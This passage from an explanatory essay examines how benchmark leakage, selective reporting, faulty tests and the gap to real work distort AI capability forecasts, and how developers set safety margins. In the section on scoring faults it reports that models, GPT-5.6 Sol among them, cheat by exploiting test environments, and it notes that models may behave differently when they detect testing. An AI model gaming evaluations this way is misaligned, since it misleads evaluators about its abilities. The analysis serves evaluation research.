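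Training on a task can produce real skill. If a model practises a lot of maths and gets better at it, its higher score is deserved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

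The strength of this reply depends on how widely the skill applies. Familiarity with lettered options helps little outside an exam. Singh and colleagues found another narrow improvement using data from the voting site Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. That training would help a customer whose requests resemble the Arena's, but a forecaster should not expect the gain to carry over to unrelated work.

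The older models' low scores also partly reflected an elicitation gap. Several scored no better than guessing and then improved sharply after fine-tuning, so they probably knew more than their original scores indicated, at least on MMLU. On this reading, the older scores were too low and the newer ones were roughly right. That would be reassuring about current models, but the difference in scores between the two groups would still overstate the improvement in capability.

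Equal training may even make forecasts easier. For the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute had an *R*² of 0.63. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the *R*² was 0.95, and models began to do better than guessing with roughly a twentieth of the compute. A developer could therefore fine-tune small models on a task and use their scores to predict a large model's score, if it planned to fine-tune the large model too.

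### Choosing which results to publish

If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the published score tends to be too high, even when nobody has trained on the test. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, using records of two million comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some companies could test several versions privately and choose which one to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10. The team found no private versions from academic laboratories.

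A developer that tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score gains some advantage from luck alone. If the versions are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, the best score will on average exceed the true value by about 1.5*σ* for 10 versions, 2.0*σ* for 27 and 2.5*σ* for 100. To see how large the random error is, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so *σ* was about 10, and the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. On the usual Elo scale, that 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, so a large jump in rank can represent a small difference in quality.

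The size of the effect on real leaderboards is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the larger figure comes from a simulation that is unrelated to Arena data and uses an arbitrary amount of variation between models. This is a good objection to the number, but taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result whatever the amount of noise.

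The Arena also replied that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison considers this irrelevant, because companies can still pick the version with the highest score and withdraw the others. If the Arena collects new votes after the release, the part of the score that is due to luck should fade. Even then, the company would have chosen a version that suits Arena voters, whose preferences may differ from those of its customers. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome, which they disclose.

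Selecting the best of several versions mainly raises the level of a trend. It also makes the slope slightly steeper while companies are increasing the number of versions they test, because going from 27 to 100 versions adds half a standard deviation to the score. The same bias affects any trend line that follows record scores, since a record is the best of many noisy results and the number of models grows every year. The Arena's distortions can also affect forecasts that use Elo ratings as an intermediate step, such as those of Pimpale and colleagues.

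### Faults in the scoring

A faulty test can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 found both problems.

OpenAI examined the 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name the description never mentions. Other tests checked for features the description left out.

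The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the other problems are sound, a model would struggle to score much above 84% without guessing what the tests required or remembering the answers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the tests may have caused at least part of that slowdown. A forecaster who read the flattening curve as a slowdown in AI progress would have underestimated that progress, which is the opposite of the usual error under Goodhart's law.

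OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After closer review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the full benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, which also includes tasks with overly lenient tests.

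If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of an 80.3% score came from broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain some of those points. The agents judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. In other cases, models may have guessed or remembered what the strict tests required. OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

The faults cannot explain most of the rise. Even if the later model passed every broken task, it must have passed at least 72% of the sound ones. The earlier model can have passed at most 33% of them, and that assumes it passed no broken tasks. The success rate on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 39 percentage points. Better scaffolds, task training, and leaked or copied answers may each account for part of that rise. OpenAI had found less leakage in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and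 no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

Copying of this kind makes it hard to decide what counts as a result. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended on how it treated attempts to cheat. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. The last column of the table shows the doubling time that each estimate would imply for the frontier horizon over the 16 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose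 horizon was one hour.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4.6 months |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.6 months |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | under 2 months |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust, so the last column only shows how much the counting rule matters. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which made the range so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

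The lowest estimate seems closest to what the model could do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also concluded, from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of the results behind that conclusion and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

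Cheating distorts both benchmark scores and their trend over time, in a direction that depends on how the evaluator treats it. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as failure will make progress look too slow, while counting it as success, or failing to notice it, will make progress look too fast. Cheating isn't limited to one company's models. *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay, quotes the UK AI Security Institute as reporting in July that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. Cheating rates also depend on the prompt and the wording of the task, as METR points out, so changing the instructions could shift a trend even if the models stayed the same.

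Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. This makes both high and low scores weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### When the order of models survives

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the equal-training experiment, argues that rankings of models often carry over to new data when their absolute scores do not. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the standard complaints about benchmarks but thinks critics overlook this success.

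His best evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Thousands of researchers competed for years on the same public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which should have been ideal conditions for Goodhart's law. Yet models ranked in much the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

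All those models learned from the same training data, so differences in preparation could not affect the ranking. Language models have no common training set, and Hardt warns that a worse model may rank higher because it has had more practice at the test. His remedy is the equal fine-tuning described above. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports it with results from two maths benchmarks. The two benchmarks ranked models quite differently when the models were tested directly, but the rankings agreed much more closely after each model had adapted to the task in the same way.

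Hardt also says that the stability of older benchmark rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Qin and colleagues found that models changed places when credit for leaked questions was removed, which is further evidence against trusting uncorrected rankings of current language models.

A reliable ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but a forecaster predicting when models will reach a given capability also needs to know how capable they are now and how fast they are improving. If every new model outranks the last on several unrelated tests, progress is probably real, but the rankings don't show how fast it is.

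### Private and refreshed tests

Many benchmark designers keep some questions private, and many also replace questions over time, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. LiveBench adds new problems every month from recent competitions and other sources, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). For First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own unpublished research, according to the newsletter article *BYOB*, so no model could have memorised the solutions. But with only ten problems, one lucky success raises a model's score by ten percentage points.

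A lower score on new questions does not prove that the old ones had leaked. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures, accuracy fell, but they concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To separate difficulty from leakage, an evaluator can use a model whose training ended before either set of questions appeared:

| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
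|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before both sets | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Model trained between the two | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

In this invented example, harder questions explain about 5 points of the newer model's drop, and the other 15 suggest that it had an advantage on the old questions. The split is approximate because the same increase in difficulty can lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by different amounts.

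A private test with the same format as the public one does little to reveal task training, because practice at that format helps on both. An evaluator can detect such training by changing the format, as in the experiment with lettered options, or by training all the models equally. Private questions also do not stop companies from choosing which results to publish, unless the companies must register every test and disclose every score. For this reason, Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena ban companies from withdrawing scores.

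Secrecy also makes a benchmark's faults much harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tasks and find their faults because the tests were public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. One compromise is to keep questions private while they are in use and publish them afterwards. Outsiders could then check the old questions and their scoring, while developers would face new ones.

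## From benchmark tasks to real work

Even a benchmark with sound scoring and no leaked answers measures success only on its own tasks. Employers and regulators care about the real work those tasks represent, and models usually do worse at it. This difference in performance is the transfer gap. Whether the gap is growing matters even more to a forecaster than its present size.

### A constant gap and a widening gap

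Suppose a model succeeds half the time on benchmark tasks that take a person 16 hours, but in real work it manages this only on tasks that take one hour. Benchmark horizons have lately doubled about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. Getting from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so real work lags the benchmark by 4 × 3.6 months, or about 14 months. In general,

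lag = log₂(*R*) × doubling time

where *R* is the benchmark horizon divided by the real-work horizon.

If *R* stays at 16, both horizons grow at the same rate. The benchmark trend then has the right slope, and a forecaster only has to add 14 months to every date. If the real-work horizon doubles more slowly, *R* grows and no fixed correction will do:

| | Real-work horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Real-work horizon doubles every 6 months |
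|---|---|---|
| *R* now | 16 | 16 |
| *R* in one year | 16 | 40 |
| *R* in two years | 16 | 102 |
| Wait until real work reaches today's benchmark horizon | 14 months | 24 months |

The gap between the two forecasts grows over time. The real-work horizon would reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in 27 months at the faster rate and 44 months at the slower one.

Estimates of *R* are rough because they depend on how long people take to do each task. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error. An error of that size in all of METR's horizons would change the lag by about four months but not how fast *R* grows. A forecaster may therefore be able to tell that a gap is widening without knowing exactly how wide it is.

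### What benchmark tasks leave out

Evaluators run the same task many times on many models, so they need tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Longer tasks also cost more. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take on a task that long.

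METR acknowledged in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) that it was unclear how its measured gains corresponded to real-world impact, since the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. The paper lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks limit resources, few punish a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same until the model acts. By contrast, a programmer who changes a company's payment system has to agree the change with colleagues, works on code that other people are editing, and may lose customers' money with one error.

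Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 "messiness factors" meant to capture such differences. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks best represent what software engineers do. He is right that it gives a better idea of what the models of early 2025 could do at work, although part of the low score may be due to length if the messier tasks also took longer. The rate of improvement matters more for a forecast, and Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks. This suggests that the gap in performance between the two is constant, but even the messiest tasks were tidy compared with most jobs.

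Witkin also objects to how METR measured human times. He estimates that each task had about three successful human attempts, mostly by people recruited through METR employees' professional networks. They earned an hourly wage, which rewards slow work, plus bonuses for success and speed, so it is hard to say which way the payments biased the times. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as 12 hours of an ordinary engineer's job, but they do not justify Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing, because the growth rate barely changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times.

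The success rate used to measure performance also contributes to the gap between benchmarks and real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. A 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, is informative about work where someone can easily check the result and try again. It is much less informative where mistakes are serious, because the tasks a model can complete reliably enough are far shorter.

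The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work might widen, though nothing above implies that it will. The main reason is that reinforcement learning, like benchmarking, works best on tasks a computer can check, so developers train most heavily on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Unless the resulting skill carries over fully to other work, benchmark scores will rise faster than general performance. Researchers need results from tasks that no computer can score to find out whether the skill carries over.

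### METR's tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included a few such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Press accounts of one task, designing new AI evaluations, seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to the short description of Faisal's article, no model clears the bar, although the article itself repeats the rating for Opus 5.5.

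These accounts are mostly consistent if the bar is a minimum standard and a useful evaluation must exceed it. Faisal describes the latest designs as promising but not usable, which supports this reading. On this reading, the claim that no model cleared the bar is wrong, or at least too strong. In a year, the best designs went from clearly inadequate to marginal, but METR still would not use any of them.

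A forecaster who counted only useful designs would see no progress. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how this can happen with any work that a person either accepts or rejects. If the quality of a model's research ideas rises from 20 to 40 to 60 to 80 over four generations, and researchers accept only ideas above 70, the acceptance rate stays at zero for three generations and then jumps. A flat record on judgement-heavy work is therefore weak evidence that models are not improving at it. METR's graded ratings are more informative, but nobody can convert a step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into a doubling time.

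Faisal also reports that the judgement tasks are few, and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. The update is good evidence of a gap on judgement-heavy work, but it can't show whether the gap is widening.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

The best data on that question come from companies that track how their own staff use AI. OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks of different lengths since September 2026, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to argue that AI performance on real work lags far behind benchmark performance and that the gap is growing.

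At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates a real-task horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also predicted horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points on the index double the 80% horizon. These predictions were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If horizons double every 3.6 months, real-task horizons lag the predictions by 18 months at OpenAI and 19 months at Google.

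The ratios are large partly because Naam compares real work with a predicted benchmark horizon. METR's chart shows a measured 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and implies a lag of 14 months. That lag is probably too short, since OpenAI's models in October were newer than Mythos Preview. Naam points out that exponential growth soon makes up a constant gap. Even a 100-fold gap, roughly how far he thinks the original *AI 2027* scenario overshot, is less than seven doublings, or about two years.

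His argument that the gap is widening is therefore the more important one. OpenAI's success rates for March and October, on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, allow a rough check. Treating these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and fitting METR's S-curve through the two points for each month gives:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
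| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.8-fold over the same seven months, so the gap would have widened about 1.5-fold at a 50% success rate and about threefold at 80%. By this calculation, OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

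The 80% figures in the table are fragile because they extrapolate far beyond the two points that determine the curve. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam's 80% figures are more trustworthy because he used OpenAI's more detailed breakdown. But Faisal reports Naam's claim that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which is hard to reconcile with METR's doubling time. Even if the real-task horizon had not grown at all, a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have widened the gap only 2.2-fold by October. The rest of the increase must come from index-based predictions that rose faster than METR's trend, or from a fall in the real-task horizon.

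### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap may come from measuring human time differently. METR times a generally skilled programmer, but Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the field might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's data uses the times of its own specialists, this difference could account for as much as a factor of ten. With the full factor of ten removed, the gap at OpenAI would be about 3.3-fold, a lag of only six months. This adjustment makes the gap smaller but doesn't show whether it is widening.

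The gap could seem to widen because researchers give agents harder work as they improve. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, found that staff were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. A four-hour task in October may therefore have been harder for an agent than a four-hour task in March. If so, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. This is the most serious objection to Naam's trend, and resolving it would require testing agents on a fixed set of real tasks.

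The labels are uncertain too. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, task length was an estimate of how long a person would need, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Such errors matter most at high success rates. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, but its size is a matter of judgement.

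Agents can also be valuable without finishing tasks alone. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. To keep the agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. These figures probably overstate the agents' value, since OpenAI sells the agents and its researchers don't pay for them, but they still suggest that researchers find the agents useful.

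Nine days before Naam's post, Davidson concluded in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He relied on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, that finding rests on scores from well-specified tests, so it is little evidence about the transfer gap. There is good evidence of a large gap in the work that agents do alone, but much weaker evidence that the gap is widening, especially at a 50% success rate.

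### Research, software and laboratory work

OpenAI's breakdown suggests that a lack of automatic checks does not fully explain the gap, since agents did not do best at writing code, as that explanation would predict. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The tasks may differ in length, but code that must work inside a large existing system is also much less self-contained than a typical benchmark problem.

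METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a real project with an automatic score, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to try to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated, very uncertainly, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. The agents were better value only for budgets up to $3,300 at most, because their returns fell as spending grew. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but that many were unoriginal.

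In software, faster coding does not always mean faster delivery. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. Development was much faster at first, but the gain faded, while the code remained more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checks. Someone still has to review, combine and maintain what an agent writes, so a faster first draft moves the delay to those later steps.

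Laboratory work needs physical skill as well. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of biology tasks either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Models of that time already scored well on biology benchmarks, but the trial found no clear sign that they helped beginners in the lab. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and newer models might do better.

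### Commercial reasons to close the gap

AI companies earn more when customers can use their models for real work. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* describes subscriptions and usage-based prices that let customers spend more as they find more value. If a model could do a job but lacks access to the right files or software, the developer loses a sale, so the developer and many other firms have a reason to provide that access.

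Coding products may already have narrowed the gap in this way. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. METR found that neither product lengthened time horizons on its benchmark. Both could be right, because METR's tasks leave out the person these products are built to work with, so the products could improve performance at work without raising benchmark scores.

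Customers can also change the work to suit the model. A company that writes down its unwritten rules, divides projects into smaller pieces and adds automatic checks makes its tasks more like benchmark tasks. This takes time and money, so it will probably happen first where the work is common and valuable. It will happen late, or not at all, where tasks are rare or people cannot agree on what a good result is.

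The gap measured today may therefore change. If *R* fell from 16 to 8 over the next year while benchmark horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the real-work horizon would grow 20-fold instead of tenfold, and a forecaster who assumed *R* would stay at 16 would underestimate progress. Companies could find out whether the gap is growing or shrinking by saving a sample of real requests, with the accompanying files and instructions, and giving it to each new model. Running the sample with both old and new tools would also separate the effect of better models from the effect of better tools.

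## Allowing for later gains when a model is judged today

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone knows what users will be able to do with it. Better tools, larger token budgets and fine-tuning may later improve the model's abilities. Evaluators can allow for this by keeping a safety margin between the measured score and the level at which the model would need stronger safeguards.

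### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability, and its developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can reach 60. Scores on this test rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If later enhancements help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, as many did in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, they will add 7 to 13 points. Larger token budgets might add another 10, slightly less than the average gain that UK AISI measured on very hard mathematics.

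| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 | 40 |
| With better tools and fine-tuning | 47 | 53 |
| With larger token budgets as well | 57 | 63 |

Better tools and fine-tuning alone would leave the model below the limit, but it might cross if budgets also grew. The model has a margin of 20 points, and estimates of the margin it needs range from 17 to 23, so the decision depends on which estimate the developer trusts.

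Adding the gains together is accurate only if they are independent, and in practice they often overlap. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, extra reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score much less with the adapter than with the Standard harness. Gains can also reinforce each other, as when a scaffold that condenses old records lets a model use a token budget it would otherwise waste. Evaluators can measure the combined gain directly by testing the best scaffold with the largest budget they can provide, but they still have to guess at the effect of methods that nobody has invented yet.

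A wide margin is safer, but if it is too wide, a developer will use extra compute on safeguards for models that do not need them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%.

### Fixing the margin in advance

A developer that chooses the margin for later gains before testing a model cannot adjust that margin afterwards to get the answer it wants. METR (2024) published an example protocol like this for models that might do serious harm on their own. The evaluator combines results from many tasks into one score, raises the score to allow for later training and elicitation, and compares the raised score with a limit.

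The score is an early version of METR's time horizon. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from 1–4 minutes to 64–256 hours, and each level's tasks take four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator adds up the success rates for all the levels to get *L*, and the score is 4^*L* minutes. A model that completes every task in the lowest three levels and none above them scores 4³, or 64 minutes.

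The protocol gives no general figure for the adjustment, but METR's experiment with GPT-4 was meant to help estimate it. METR's own scaffolding added 8 points. The same gain on four of the seven levels would raise *L* by 0.32 and make the horizon 1.6 times as long. OpenAI's further training added about 25 points, and a gain of that size on those four levels would make the horizon four times as long. The right adjustment therefore depends heavily on how much scaffolding and further training the developer has already done.

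METR did offer one rule, which it called "very conservative". If a model's horizon is below one hour, releasing it, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Leading models no longer meet the one-hour condition. METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, using a different formula, but the difference in formula hardly matters when the estimate is so far above the limit.

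METR expected evaluators to reach such a limit before models were truly dangerous. It suggested that in many such cases developers should pause and build better tests, but warned that they might design the new tests to get the result they wanted.

Evaluators can also reduce the margin they need by fixing obvious problems first. In separate guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, such as refusals or a scaffold that cuts off the instructions, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. METR recommends repairing spurious failures or counting them as successes, because another team could easily remove them. It based these categories on experience and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

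### Testing again

A margin need not cover a model's whole life if evaluators test the model again. It only has to cover the gains that arrive before they can find and respond to a problem:

margin = monthly gain × (months between tests + months needed to respond)

Suppose users' discoveries raise the example model's score by one point a month. If evaluators test it every six months and need two months to run the tests and strengthen the safeguards, the margin has to be at least 8 points, so the model's 20-point margin is ample.

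Developers can also retest after a set gain instead of on a set date. Before 2026, Anthropic ran full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). In the example, a fourfold increase adds 6 points. A commentator on the forum thread *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* tentatively read the company's early policy as placing its warning level at least sixfold below the real limit, which would be worth about 8 points. Under both rules, a model could have used 6 of those 8 points by its next test, leaving about 2 for gains the compute measure misses, such as those from a new scaffold built by outsiders.

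Re-testing works badly if ability rises in jumps. A dangerous ability might appear between two tests, or one improvement might produce it at the same time as the weaker ability that was supposed to give warning of it.

### Agreeing on a probability

Evaluators can instead forecast the range of scores a model might reach and agree beforehand how much of that range must lie below the limit. Suppose a forecaster allows for some overlap between the gains and expects the example model to reach 55, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about an 8% chance of passing the limit of 60. A developer that had agreed to keep the forecast's 95th percentile below the limit would have to strengthen its safeguards, because that percentile is 60.8. It would not have to if it had agreed to use the 90th percentile, which is 59.5.

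The choice between 90% and 95% depends on how much risk people will accept. METR's protocol suggests, as an example, that the next few increases in scale should carry less than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If an unprotected model above the limit had a 2% chance of causing one, a 5% chance of crossing the limit would already bring the risk to 0.1%.

This method makes the uncertainty visible, but it needs data that evaluators mostly lack. They would have to measure how much a score rises with ten or a hundred times as much elicitation effort, and estimate how quickly elicitation methods improve. In 2024, METR listed such experiments as future work. Without these experiments, the standard deviation is largely a guess, and the 95th percentile depends directly on it.

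### What the EU and developers require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines all three approaches. Its chapter on the most capable models, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, asks developers to apply a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must account for later improvements, poor elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, but the code gives no number. A sample framework that METR (2025) modelled on the code also asks for "appropriate safety margins" without a number.

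The code is more specific about elicitation. Developers have to at least match what the relevant attackers could do to draw out a model's capabilities, and they have to test with the tools they expect customers to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practice with this rule. It describes evaluations that used flexible token limits for hacking and counted the best of five attempts on some questions about weapons.

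Developers also have to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an increase in compute. If they deliberately change a model in a way that materially affects its abilities, they must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip an update if, among other exceptions, the model's capabilities have not changed.

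A developer may not know that outsiders have made its model more capable. The code partly deals with this by asking developers to collect information after release and to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level, and may give the estimate as a probability distribution.

The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

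Anthropic rewrote its AI safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company had become increasingly unsure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. This is a good reason to publish a fuller argument instead of a pass or fail, but a fuller argument also gives the company more room to reach the conclusion it prefers. In April, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the company gave an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to request outside review of these reports. METR later found that the August report understated the acceleration of research, which suggests that such reviews are worthwhile.

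Further tests changed OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra within a month. In August the company said the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that it had. OpenAI describes this level in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so the assessment already allows for some elicitation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

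OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how capable models may become. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while further training and better tools made it much more capable. The other evaluations would have to detect most of these later gains.

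### The lower-bound argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish how capable a model might become. Completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing one sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do.

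Their main example concerns buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw in programs. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% when given one attempt at each and 100% when given several.

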